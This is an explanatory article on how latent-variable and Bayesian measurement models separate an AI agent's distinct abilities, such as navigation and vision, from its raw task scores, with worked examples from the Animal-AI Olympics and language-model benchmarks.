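# How latent-variable models separate an AI agent's abilities from its task scores

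## Why does a test score not show which ability an agent lacks?

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's reasoning ability. A latent-variable model is a statistical model that estimates it from observable data, such as answers on a test. Psychologists have used these models for about a century. Researchers now also use them to evaluate AI agents, which are AI systems that attempt tasks such as steering a body through a simulated arena or answering questions in text. In these evaluations, the latent variables are the agent's abilities, and the data are a record of which tasks it passed and failed.

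A test score is hard to interpret because most tasks need several abilities at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall the reward is behind, and navigate over ramps and around the wall to reach it. If the agent fails, it may lack object permanence, have a poor memory, or be bad at navigating, and the failure looks much the same in each case.

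A pass is as hard to interpret as a failure. Suppose an agent watches a reward roll left behind a screen. It may have object permanence but fail because it takes a long route and runs out of time. It could also pass without object permanence if its training happened to reward it for walking forwards a few steps and turning left. If the evaluator wants to measure object permanence (the target ability), then navigation, memory and the habit of turning left are confounds, which are things other than the target ability that change the score.

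Developmental psychologists have the same trouble with infants. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts that babies as young as 3.5 months look longer when a drawbridge seems to pass through the place where an object should block it, which suggests that they know the hidden object is still there. Yet nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another. Piaget took these errors as a sign that object permanence is still fragile at that age. But searching demands more of infants than looking does, and researchers still disagree about what the errors show.

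The physicist Pierre Duhem described an older and more general form of this problem. He argued that a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or some assumption is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not fit Newton's theory. Astronomers kept the theory, blamed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit did not fit either, they looked for another unseen planet but found none, because this time the theory was wrong. Similarly, when an agent fails a task that needs three abilities, its score does not show which of them it lacks.

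Test scores can also misrepresent the abilities of large language models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports how several models did on 480 puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort and without tools, solved 77% of them when the grids were given as numbers and 6% when they were given as images. People solved 73% from images. The rules were the same in both formats, so at least one of o3's scores is a bad measure of its ability to find them. Both may well be, since some of the correct answers to the number versions came from rules the puzzle designers never intended. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead counted how often each number appeared, sorted the rarest ones and returned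 the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

The newest models still show the pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, the top models solved 99.3% or more of the groups of related questions at least once in four tries, but none was consistently right on more than 92.4%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a wrong answer on this test is weak evidence that the model lacks the other abilities the question required.

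### Averages and category scores

Evaluators usually report an average score over many tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to reporting that a high jumper cleared 85% of attempts, which is nearly useless without the heights of the bars. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is much more useful, because it predicts failure at three. The height of the bar corresponds to a task's demand, which is how much of a given ability the task needs.

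Averaging also hides differences between agents. Burden and colleagues analysed 68 entrants to a competition in which agents had to find and reach rewards in an arena. Two of them, cocel and sparklemotion, each passed 36% of the tasks. Both had estimated navigation abilities near the bottom of the scale, but their estimated visual abilities were 1.07 for cocel and 0.59 for sparklemotion, on a scale from 0 to 1.9. This gap is suggestive at best, because the estimates have standard deviations of about 0.5.

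A language model's average score can also unintentionally reflect one ability more than others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and found that the overall score mostly reflects how well a model retrieves facts and, to a lesser extent, how well it reasons. Someone who used the overall score to pick the top 50 models for work that needs a lot of reasoning would miss roughly 22% of the models they would have picked using the science and mathematics questions.

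Reporting a separate score for each category of task is of limited help. The tasks in an "object permanence" category, such as the one with the three walls, would all still require navigation. Category scores also depend on how hard each category's tasks are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and estimated each question's difficulty from the results. According to NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, the chemistry questions were harder for these models than the physics or biology ones. So a model that scores lower on chemistry than on physics may know chemistry just as well but have faced harder questions. It is also possible that all 22 models are weak at chemistry, and the scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

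### The one-ability model

Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, deals with difficulty by putting it on the same scale as ability. The simplest member is the Rasch model, which Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, write in a form equivalent to this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent has a 0.5 chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 0.73 when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and to 0.88 when it is two units above, and falls to 0.27 when it is one unit below. For the high jumper, a miss at a low bar therefore lowers the estimate of ability a lot, while a miss at a high bar barely lowers it.

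A model with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task does not handle the three walls. An agent that understands where the reward is but falls off a ramp just gets a lower number. Single scores can still predict benchmark results well, as they do in the model of AI progress described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). But the paper also notes that one system can beat another at coding and lose to it on images. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, on which systems with strong coding but poor vision and mathematics stood out. One number can therefore summarize how well an agent does overall without helping to explain a particular failure.

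### Combining results with Bayes' rule

To explain a failure, an evaluator has to weigh several abilities at once. Bayes' rule does this. It starts from a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the result comes in, and yields a posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(hypothesis | result) = P(result | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(result)

Take a simplified hidden-reward task that needs only object permanence and navigation, and treat each ability as either present or absent. Say that each is present with probability 0.5, independently of the other. An agent with both abilities passes with probability 0.9, since even a competent agent slips sometimes. Any other agent passes with probability 0.1, through luck or a trick. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

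The agent fails once. Over all four combinations of abilities, the chance of a failure was 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70. Agents with object permanence contribute 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.25 to that total. The posterior probability of object permanence is therefore 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36, down from 0.50. The probability of navigation also falls to 0.36, because both abilities affect the chance of failure in the same way.

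Repeating the same task hardly helps. Even after a hundred failures in a row, the probability that the agent has object permanence would stay just above one third, because lacking only object permanence, only navigation, or both would explain the failures equally well.

A control task, which leaves out the target ability and keeps the other demands, does help. In this case, the reward is in plain view, so the agent only needs to navigate. It passes with probability 0.9 if it can navigate and 0.1 if it cannot. Suppose the agent passes.

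| Object permanence | Navigation | Prior | After failing the hidden-reward task | After also passing the control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| present | absent | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| absent | present | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| absent | absent | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Adding up the rows, and rounding only at the end, gives a probability of 0.17 that the agent has object permanence and 0.83 that it can navigate. The control task did not involve object permanence, but passing it cut the probability of object permanence by more than half because it made bad navigation, the main rival explanation of the first failure, unlikely. If the agent had failed the control task instead, the probability of object permanence would have risen back to 0.48, almost where it started, and the probability of navigation would have dropped to 0.06, because bad navigation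 would then explain both failures.

Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation. An evaluator compares results on tasks with different demands to infer which combination of abilities best explains all the results.

A pass is also weaker evidence of an ability when agents without it can pass by using a trick. If agents missing either ability rarely pass the hidden-reward task, a single pass would raise the probability that an agent has object permanence from 0.50 to 0.83. If a trick let those agents pass half the time, the same pass would raise it only to 0.58.

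Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, ran something close to a control task on real models, using visual puzzles. A model first described each image separately in words, so that the descriptions could not reveal the rule connecting the images. A model then used the descriptions to solve the puzzle. The same model did significantly better this way than from the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weak one did the reasoning, the pair performed almost as well as the strong model alone, so most of the gap between the two models came from perception.

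Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception. That figure probably makes the models' reasoning look a little better than it is, because they attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes before reasoning. If a model misread the image, they counted a perception failure even if the model would also have got the rule wrong. This choice does not affect the comparison between the two ways of solving the puzzles.

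### Other agents' results, or the demands of the task

The calculation above used one agent's results, but many latent-variable models need results from more than one. Factor analysis finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together across many test-takers, and treats each group as a sign of a shared ability. Classical item response theory also needs a population, because it estimates an item's difficulty from which test-takers pass it. Truong and Koyejo use results from 172 models in one collection and 4,416 in another. Smaller samples cause problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early factor analysis of 29 language models whose fit fell below the usual standard in social science, a result attributed to the small sample.

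Ability estimates depend on the population tested, however large the sample. The Rasch formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave all its predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero for the scale, usually the average test-taker or the average item. Burden and colleagues object that an agent's estimated ability can then change merely because other agents join the data. This is tolerable in human testing because adults are a fairly stable population and share many abilities. Someone giving a memory test, for example, can usually assume that the person can see the page. But the population of AI systems changes every month, and Prunty and colleagues stress that an AI system can lack elementary abilities while far exceeding people in others.

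The alternative is to state each task's demands in advance and compare the agent with those. Voudouris, in a blog post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, gives the example of a self-driving car on roads with more or fewer bends, in more or less fog. If the evaluator knows how bendy and how foggy each drive was, they can estimate how well the car copes with each from its own record, without data from other cars. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply the idea to language models. In their illustration, a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

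Burden and colleagues combine stated demands with Bayes' rule in networks they call measurement layouts, which link an agent's abilities and a task's demands to the result. To work from a single agent's results, an evaluator must know the tasks well enough to state their demands correctly. The tasks must also be numerous and varied enough to separate one explanation from another, because there are no other agents' results to draw on. For example, an evaluator who tested the car only on foggy mountain roads could not tell whether the fog or the bends had made it fail.

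## How does a model infer several abilities from passes and failures?

Burden and colleagues introduced measurement layouts in September 2023. In their first example, they estimate two abilities for each of 68 agents, using only that agent's own passes and failures on 69 tasks.

A measurement layout is a network of quantities linked by arrows. Each arrow means that one quantity depends on another, and the arrows never form a loop. The network starts from the features of the task and the traits of the agent, runs through intermediate quantities that nobody observes, and ends at the result. At each step, a formula called a linking function turns the incoming quantities into the next one. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later study that applies the method to groups of agents, points out that the evaluator observes both the demands and the results, unlike in item response theory, so only the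 agent's traits have to be inferred.

### The tasks

The results come from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019. Developers submitted agents, most of which had learned by trial and error, and the organisers ran them on tasks that the developers had not seen, adapted from experiments with animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the arena as a square of 40 by 40 units and the agent as a ball one unit across. The agent receives images from its own viewpoint and can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It gains points by touching a reward and loses a small fraction of a point with every time step. It passes if its total reaches a threshold set by the task's designer.

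Burden and colleagues picked 69 tasks that need only simple goal-directed behaviour: the agent has to find a reward and go to it. These are 23 designs in three variations each. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, had already analysed the same 68 agents on a slightly larger set of tasks, and had worked out the features of each task by hand from the competition's records. The layout uses four features:

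- **Distance** is how far the reward is from where the agent starts.
- **Size** is the size of the reward, with the scale reversed. Small rewards are harder to see, so reversing the scale makes a higher number mean a harder task, as it does for distance.
- **Behind** is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind.
- **Side** is −1 if the reward is to the left, 0 if it is centred and 1 if it is to the right.

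The first three should affect a task's difficulty. A competent agent can turn either way, so side should not matter, but some agents may still favour one direction.

### Abilities, bias and noise

Four unknown numbers describe each agent. Navigation ability reflects how distant a reward the agent can reach, and visual ability reflects how small a reward it can see. Left-right bias is a preference for moving to one side, and is positive if the agent prefers the right. Noise is the part of the agent's record that is unrelated to the task's features.

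The model includes bias and noise terms to keep an agent's habits and random errors from distorting its ability estimates. An agent that always veers right will pass some tasks because the reward happens to be on the right. Without a bias term, those passes would count as evidence of good navigation. A noise term can account for a strong agent's random failure on an easy task, so that the failure doesn't lower its estimated ability much.

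| Quantity | Kind | Range | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | task feature | 0 to 5.3 | none (observed) |
| Size (reversed) | task feature | 0 to 1.9 | none (observed) |
| Behind | task feature | 0, 0.5 or 1 | none (observed) |
| Side | task feature | −1, 0 or 1 | none (observed) |
| Navigation ability | ability | 0 to 5.3 | flat |
| Visual ability | ability | 0 to 1.9 | flat |
| Left-right bias | bias | any number | normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
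| Noise | noise | 0 to 1 | flat |

A flat prior makes every value in the range equally likely before any results are observed. The normal prior on the bias makes small preferences more likely than large ones, and left and right preferences equally likely.

### The linking functions

For each ability, the layout takes the margin, which is the ability minus the demand, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

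logistic(margin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

This is the Rasch formula again, with a stated demand in place of an estimated difficulty. For vision, the demand is just the reversed size of the reward:

visual performance = logistic(visual ability − size)

Navigation takes two lines, because the bias can help or hurt:

left-right effect = left-right bias × side

navigation performance = logistic(navigation ability − distance × (½ × behind + 1) + left-right effect)

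A reward straight ahead counts at its actual distance, one to the side at 1.25 times its distance, and one behind the agent at 1.5 times, since the agent has to turn round and look for it. The product of the agent's bias and the reward's side is positive when the two are on the same side, which raises the margin, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

Burden and colleagues chose the value of one half in this formula and could hardly have estimated it from the results. In the larger set of tasks, Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between a reward's distance and its being behind the agent, so distant rewards tended to be behind the agent too. This does little harm to the layout's two abilities, because both features are assigned to navigation. It would have been a serious problem for a model with separate abilities for covering distance and turning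 round.

Navigation performance and visual performance are both intermediate quantities. Nobody sees an agent succeed at "the visual part" of a task. The last formula combines them into something that can be compared with a pass or a failure:

chance of success = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × (1 − average success)

The model multiplies the two performances because the abilities are non-compensatory here. Good steering does not help an agent that cannot see the reward. Other tasks may call for other rules. Average success is the share of tasks the agent passed. If noise is 0, the chance of success depends only on the agent's profile and the task's demands, and if noise is 1, it is the same for every task.

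The noise term contains the agent's failure rate instead of its success rate, so noise lowers a strong agent's chance of passing and raises a weak agent's. This fits the idea of noise as a source of exceptions, such as a slip by a good agent or a lucky pass by a bad one.

### Why abilities have units

When ability equals demand, the margin is 0 and the logistic function gives 0.5. An agent with a navigation ability of 2.50 therefore has a navigation performance of 0.5 for a reward straight ahead at a distance of 2.50. Navigation ability is in the same units as distance. If an evaluator measured distance in metres and estimated an agent's ability at 20, the agent would navigate well to rewards much closer than 20 metres and almost always fail to reach rewards much further away.

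The same reasoning explains the abilities' ranges. If no reward is further away than 5.3, the tasks give little evidence of how an agent would cope at 10, so the scale stops at 5.3. Burnell and colleagues had expressed distance and size in standard deviations, and the 2023 scales are probably the same ones, shifted to start at zero. The 2023 scales do not use the arena's own units, since the arena is 40 units wide.

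The choice of unit matters because the formulas contain no separate number for how sharply performance falls as demand rises. With distance in metres, navigation performance falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over about ten metres, but with distance in centimetres, the same formula would make it fall by the same amount over about ten centimetres. An evaluator who uses this kind of linking function has to choose a scale on which one unit makes a sensible difference, or add a term that sets the slope.

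### Predicting one result

Once an agent has a profile, we can predict its result on a new task with arithmetic. For example, the agent Juohmaru passed 54% of the tasks, and its profile has an estimated navigation ability of 2.50, visual ability of 0.92 and noise of 0.26. Suppose the reward in a new task is centred, behind the agent, at distance 3, with a size value of 0.5.

1. The reward is centred, so side is 0 and the left-right effect is 0.
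2. The navigation demand is 3 × (½ × 1 + 1) = 4.5, and the margin is 2.50 − 4.5 = −2.0. Navigation performance is logistic(−2.0) = 0.12.
3. The visual margin is 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42. Visual performance is logistic(0.42) = 0.60.
4. The product of the two is 0.07.
5. Mixing in the noise gives 0.74 × 0.07 + 0.26 × 0.46 = 0.17.

Juohmaru will probably fail because the reward is too far behind it to reach reliably, although it would see the reward more than half the time. Its chance of success is 0.17, and more than two thirds of that comes from noise. If the same reward were straight ahead at distance 1, navigation performance would rise to 0.82 and the chance of success to 0.48.

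This calculation treats the four estimates as exact. A fuller prediction would average the results over many plausible profiles. For Juohmaru, that gives roughly 0.19 instead of 0.17, because the agent may be a better navigator than estimated, and when the chance of success is this low, underestimating its ability changes the result more than overestimating it by the same amount.

### Working backwards from the results

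Evaluators have to reason in the other direction, from the results to the profile. The formulas also help with this, since they give the probability of any result under any profile.

Suppose Juohmaru fails the task above. The chance of that failure was 0.83 if its navigation ability is 2.50, and 0.66 if its navigation ability is 4.50 and everything else is the same. The failure therefore favours the lower value, but only by a factor of about 1.3. A pass would have favoured the higher value by a factor of 2. Each result is weak evidence on its own, but the factors from all 69 results multiply, so profiles that fit the whole pattern become more probable than those that do not.

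To apply Bayes' rule, the evaluator needs the probability of all the results under a given profile. This is the product of 69 numbers, one for each task. Each number is the chance of success if the agent passed the task, or one minus that chance if it failed. Both this product and the prior are easy to compute for any profile.

The posterior is hard to compute because of the denominator of Bayes' rule, P(results). In the earlier example of the hidden reward, an agent could have only four combinations of abilities, so P(results) was a sum of four terms. Here the four unknowns can take any value in their ranges, so the sum becomes an integral over all four. Because each of the 69 factors contains a product of logistic functions, the integral can't be written as a formula, and the posterior therefore has no closed form.

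A fine grid with 100 values for each of the four unknowns would contain 100 million profiles, which a computer can manage. But Burden and colleagues also built a larger layout for object permanence, with nine unknowns, for which the same grid would need 10^18 profiles.

### Sampling from the posterior

Evaluators usually handle this by drawing many profiles at random, with more probable profiles drawn more often. The collection approximates the posterior. For example, the evaluator estimates an agent's navigation ability by averaging the navigation ability of the profiles in the collection.

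Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample ability profiles from the posterior distribution. A simple version starts from any profile and proposes a small random change to it. It then computes a score for the old and new profiles, which is the prior times the probability of the results given that profile. If the new profile scores higher, the chain moves there. If it scores half as high, the chain moves there with probability one half and otherwise stays put. The chain records its current profile and repeats the process. Each move depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels and doesn't have to be computed. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

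Small random changes are slow, however, because the chain keeps returning to profiles near those it has already visited. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is faster. It treats the current profile as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It pushes the particle in a random direction and uses the slope of the surface to follow its motion for a number of steps. The particle can end up far from where it started and still be at a plausible profile. According to *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2014), the computation needed for each effectively independent draw grows roughly as the square of the number of unknowns with small random changes, but only as the 5/4 power with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

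The user of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has to decide how many steps the particle should take. The chain goes back to wandering if there are too few, and the particle wastes computation by looping back towards its starting point if there are too many. Hoffman and Gelman's No-U-Turn Sampler removes this choice. It extends the path both forwards and backwards in time, adding one step, then two, then four, and stops when the path begins to double back on itself. It then picks the next profile from the points along the path, under rules that keep the long-run proportions correct. It also tunes the length of each step automatically. A version of this sampler is now arguably the default for general Bayesian work (*Towards practical PDMP sampling*, 2025).

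Burden and colleagues used the sampler through PyMC, a free Python library. A PyMC user defines the priors and linking functions, marks the results as observed, and calls one function to draw the samples. The sampler needs slopes, so every linking function has to be smooth, which rules out abrupt steps such as "pass if ability exceeds demand".

They fitted the layout to each agent separately, with two chains. They discarded each chain's first 1,000 draws, which tuned the sampler, and kept the next 1,000, so about 2,000 profiles represent each agent's posterior. The sampler reported no divergences. A divergence is a path where the simulated motion goes badly wrong, and it can mean that the chain is missing part of the posterior. The whole analysis ran on a free online service without a graphics processor.

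These settings are modest but probably adequate for four unknowns. Chains with different starting points should end up describing the same posterior, so running more than one helps check the result. Two chains provide a weaker check than the four in the standard example given by Abril-Pla, Andreani and colleagues (2023) in *PyMC*. The number of draws also limits precision. Even if all 2,000 were independent, sampling alone would give Juohmaru's average navigation ability of 2.50 a random error of about 0.02. That is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the agent's ability, which has a standard deviation of 1.08.

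### What the profiles showed

For the strongest and weakest agents, the ability profiles add little to the average score. Trrrrr, the winner of the competition, passed 99% of these tasks and has estimates near the top of both scales. The agent ice-play passed 4% and has estimates near the bottom. The two abilities are positively correlated across all 68 agents. The profiles are more informative in the middle of the range, where agents can reach similar scores with different combinations of the two abilities. This table gives each estimate as the posterior mean ± standard deviation.

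| Agent | Success | Navigation | Vision | Left-right bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 0.99 | 4.79 ± 0.41 | 1.85 ± 0.08 | −0.13 ± 0.86 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Redstone Blockchain AI | 0.58 | 1.84 ± 0.68 | 1.55 ± 0.30 | 0.52 ± 0.65 | 0.20 ± 0.15 |
| jinrohs | 0.57 | 2.98 ± 1.10 | 1.02 ± 0.42 | −0.73 ± 1.03 | 0.25 ± 0.16 |
| Juohmaru | 0.54 | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.14 ± 0.85 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |
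| daydayup | 0.52 | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 0.08 ± 0.98 | 0.48 ± 0.20 |
| Thursday | 0.30 | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 1.14 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.06 |
| MadStorks | 0.28 | 0.39 ± 0.33 | 0.32 ± 0.27 | 0.19 ± 0.79 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |

Redstone Blockchain AI and jinrohs have almost the same score, but the first appears to see better and the second appears to navigate better. Juohmaru and daydayup differ mainly in noise. Juohmaru's performance declines predictably as rewards get smaller or further away, or are hidden behind the agent, whereas nearly half of daydayup's predicted chance of success is a constant that does not depend on the task.

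Thursday and MadStorks show what the bias term does. Thursday has higher navigation ability than MadStorks and about the same vision, but it passed only 2 percentage points more of the tasks. Burden and colleagues attribute the small gap to Thursday's stronger bias to the right. For a reward at distance 2 on the right, the formulas give Thursday a navigation performance of 0.34 and MadStorks 0.13. On the left, Thursday's falls to 0.05, below MadStorks's 0.09.

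Comparing the posterior with the prior helps show how far to trust these contrasts. The flat prior on vision has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Juohmaru's estimate after 69 tasks is 0.92 ± 0.44, so the evaluators learned rather little about its vision from the results. Cocel apparently has better vision than sparklemotion, which had the same score, but cocel's estimate of 1.07 ± 0.51 is also close to the prior. The results narrowed the navigation estimate somewhat more, with Juohmaru's standard deviation falling from 1.53 to 1.08. Vision is hard to estimate partly because the scale is short. For an agent with Juohmaru's visual ability, visual performance only falls from 0.72 for the largest reward to 0.27 for the smallest, so a pass or a failure at either end is weak evidence.

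The bias estimates are even less certain. Their prior has a standard deviation of 1, and most of the posteriors have standard deviations between 0.65 and 1. Even the largest bias in the competition, Thursday's 1.14 ± 0.76, is only suggestive. The layout also seems to have missed a bias. Burnell and colleagues had noticed that sparklemotion did much better with rewards on one side than on the other, but the layout's estimate of its bias is 0.01 ± 0.81. The disagreement may be because the two analyses used different sets of tasks, or because the layout modelled the pattern as noise, which it estimated at 0.31 for this agent.

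Eleven of the weaker agents each passed 26% of the tasks and had nearly identical inferred profiles, including a rightward bias of about 0.7. They may have been copies of one program, or different programs that had learned the same poor behaviour. Since Burden and colleagues fitted every agent separately, the close agreement at least suggests that the sampler gives stable estimates.

Burden and colleagues treat wide posteriors as a reason to revise the evaluation, because either it has too few tasks or the layout lacks an ability or bias that affects the results. For an agent like Juohmaru, they suggest concentrating on tasks near the point where it starts to fail, because rewards it almost always or almost never reaches provide little information about its limit.

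### Predicting tasks that the model had not seen

If the profiles capture something real, they should predict results that weren't used to estimate them. Burden and colleagues held back a random 20% of the tasks, about 14, and fitted the layout to the rest. They compared its predictions on the held-back tasks with a baseline that sets the chance of success on every task to the agent's average score. Because the data set was small, they repeated this 15 times with different random splits and averaged the scores.

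They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. In the example above, the layout gave Juohmaru a 0.17 chance of passing. If the agent failed, the squared error would be 0.03, against 0.29 for a baseline prediction of 0.54. If the agent passed, it would be 0.68 against 0.21, so confident predictions improve the score only if they are usually right.

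The layout had lower Brier scores than the baseline for agents with success rates between 0.2 and 0.7. Better predictions are most useful for these agents because their average score is a poor predictor of individual results. For agents that pass or fail nearly everything, the average already predicts results very well and is hard to improve on.

The published formulas also limit how well the layout can predict the best agents' results. Visual ability cannot exceed 1.9, so visual performance cannot exceed logistic(1.9) = 0.87, even for the largest reward. With Trrrrr's estimated profile, the predicted chance of success is at most about 0.84, although the agent passed 99% of the tasks. A steeper linking function for vision would remove this limit.

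The test was also fairly easy. Each of the 23 designs has three variations, so a random split nearly always leaves at least one variation of a held-back task among the tasks used for fitting. Success therefore shows that the profiles carry over to new versions of familiar tasks, which is easier than carrying over to new kinds.

An average score is a weak baseline because it gives the same prediction for every task. Burnell and colleagues had already beaten it in 2022 with a decision tree, an ordinary machine-learning method that splits tasks by their features. Their tree used the agent's identity, the reward's size and distance, and whether the reward was in front of or behind the agent. On the quarter of the results held out for testing, the tree had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.176 for predictions from each agent's average. The tree was trained on all the agents together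 and doesn't estimate abilities, so it can't replace a layout as an explanation of why an agent fails. But Burden and colleagues did not compare their layout with a decision tree, so their results don't show whether modelling navigation and vision gives any better predictions than a method that models neither.

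## Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another on some tasks but not on others, and Prunty and colleagues give an example of each. People who tend to forget what they meant to do can make up for it by planning carefully. But excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help someone drive a car if they have never learned the actions involved.

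A latent-variable model with several abilities needs a rule for combining them within one task. The layout for the arena used a product, but there are several other rules, and the choice affects both the predicted chance of success and what an evaluator can conclude from a failure.

### The rules

Most of the rules turn the margins into a single number, z, and take logistic(z) as the chance of success. In the formulas below, the intercept a is a constant that shifts z by the same amount on every task.

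- **Weighted sum:** z = a + weight₁ × margin₁ + weight₂ × margin₂ + …
- **Mean:** z = a + mean of the margins
- **Strict minimum:** z = a + smallest margin
- **Soft minimum:** z = a − (1/t) × log(mean of exp(−t × margin))

The product rule applies the logistic function to each margin first and then multiplies:

- **Product:** chance of success = logistic(margin₁) × logistic(margin₂) × …

The weighted sum and the mean are compensatory, while the strict minimum and the product are non-compensatory. Under the mean rule, a one-unit surplus in one ability cancels a one-unit shortfall in another. Prunty and colleagues prefer the mean to a plain sum because it keeps tasks that need many abilities comparable with tasks that need few.

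The soft minimum moves from the mean toward the strict minimum as t, which Prunty and colleagues call the temperature, increases. When t is close to 0, exp(−t × margin) is almost equal to 1 − t × margin, and the formula reduces to the mean. When t is large, the smallest margin produces by far the largest exponential, so it alone determines z. The soft minimum is also smooth, whereas the strict minimum has a kink wherever two margins are equal, which can cause difficulty for samplers that use slopes.

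Suppose a task needs two abilities, the agent's margins are +2 and −2, and a is 0. The mean margin is 0, so the mean rule gives a 0.50 chance of success. For the soft minimum with t = 1, exp(−2) is 0.14 and exp(2) is 7.39. Their mean is 3.76, and the logarithm of that is 1.32, so the chance of success is logistic(−1.32) = 0.21. The strict minimum gives logistic(−2) = 0.12, and the product gives 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.10. The table shows results for other pairs of margins.

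| Rule | +2 and +2 | +2 and −2 | −2 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with weights of 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Soft minimum, t = 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Strict minimum | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The product is the only one of these rules under which each extra ability adds another chance to fail. An agent with a margin of +2 on each of eight abilities would pass 88% of the time under the mean or either minimum, but only 36% of the time under the product. The effect is small for a layout with two abilities but large for a battery whose tasks need most of eight abilities.

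Burden and colleagues describe multiplication as a quantitative version of a logical "and", and addition as a version of "or". The comparison with "or" is rather loose. If either ability were enough on its own, and each succeeded or failed independently, the agent with margins of +2 and −2 would pass about 90% of the time, not the 50% that adding the margins gives.

The rule also affects how much a failure tells the evaluator about each ability. Suppose an agent fails a task on which control tasks have shown its navigation margin to be −2, and the evaluator wants to know whether its vision margin is +2 or −2. Under the mean rule, the chance of failure is 0.50 with good vision and 0.88 with bad vision, so failure is 1.8 times as likely with bad vision. Under the product rule, it is only 1.1 times as likely. Under the strict minimum, the failure is no evidence about vision, because the navigation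 margin of −2 sets the chance of failure in both cases. A pass would be about 7 times as likely with good vision under the product rule, but an agent that navigates this badly would rarely pass.

### Tasks with stages

The product rule comes from psychometrics. *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models* (Spray, Davey and colleagues, 1990) traces it to work by Sympson in 1978 and Embretson in 1984. Embretson had already published a version as Susan Whitely in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests* (1980).

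Her argument for it is that many test items have stages. To solve a verbal analogy, a person has to work out the rule that connects the words, then find the answer that fits it. Someone who has the wrong rule gains nothing from being good at the second stage. Embretson and Yang (2006) write in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* that a compensatory rule is inappropriate when later stages need correct information from earlier ones.

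The multicomponent latent trait model gives each person a separate ability for each stage, and each item a separate difficulty for each stage. The chance of completing one stage follows the Rasch formula, and the chance of solving the whole item is the product:

P(solving the item) = logistic(ability₁ − difficulty₁) × logistic(ability₂ − difficulty₂)

Results on whole items are a poor guide to the separate factors. A success rate of about 0.10 could come from 0.88 × 0.12, 0.12 × 0.88 or 0.32 × 0.32. Whitely therefore tested the stages separately. People first solved ordinary analogies and later did two subtasks made from the same items. In one, they saw the analogy without answer choices and had to state the rule. In the other, they were given the correct rule and had to pick the answer.

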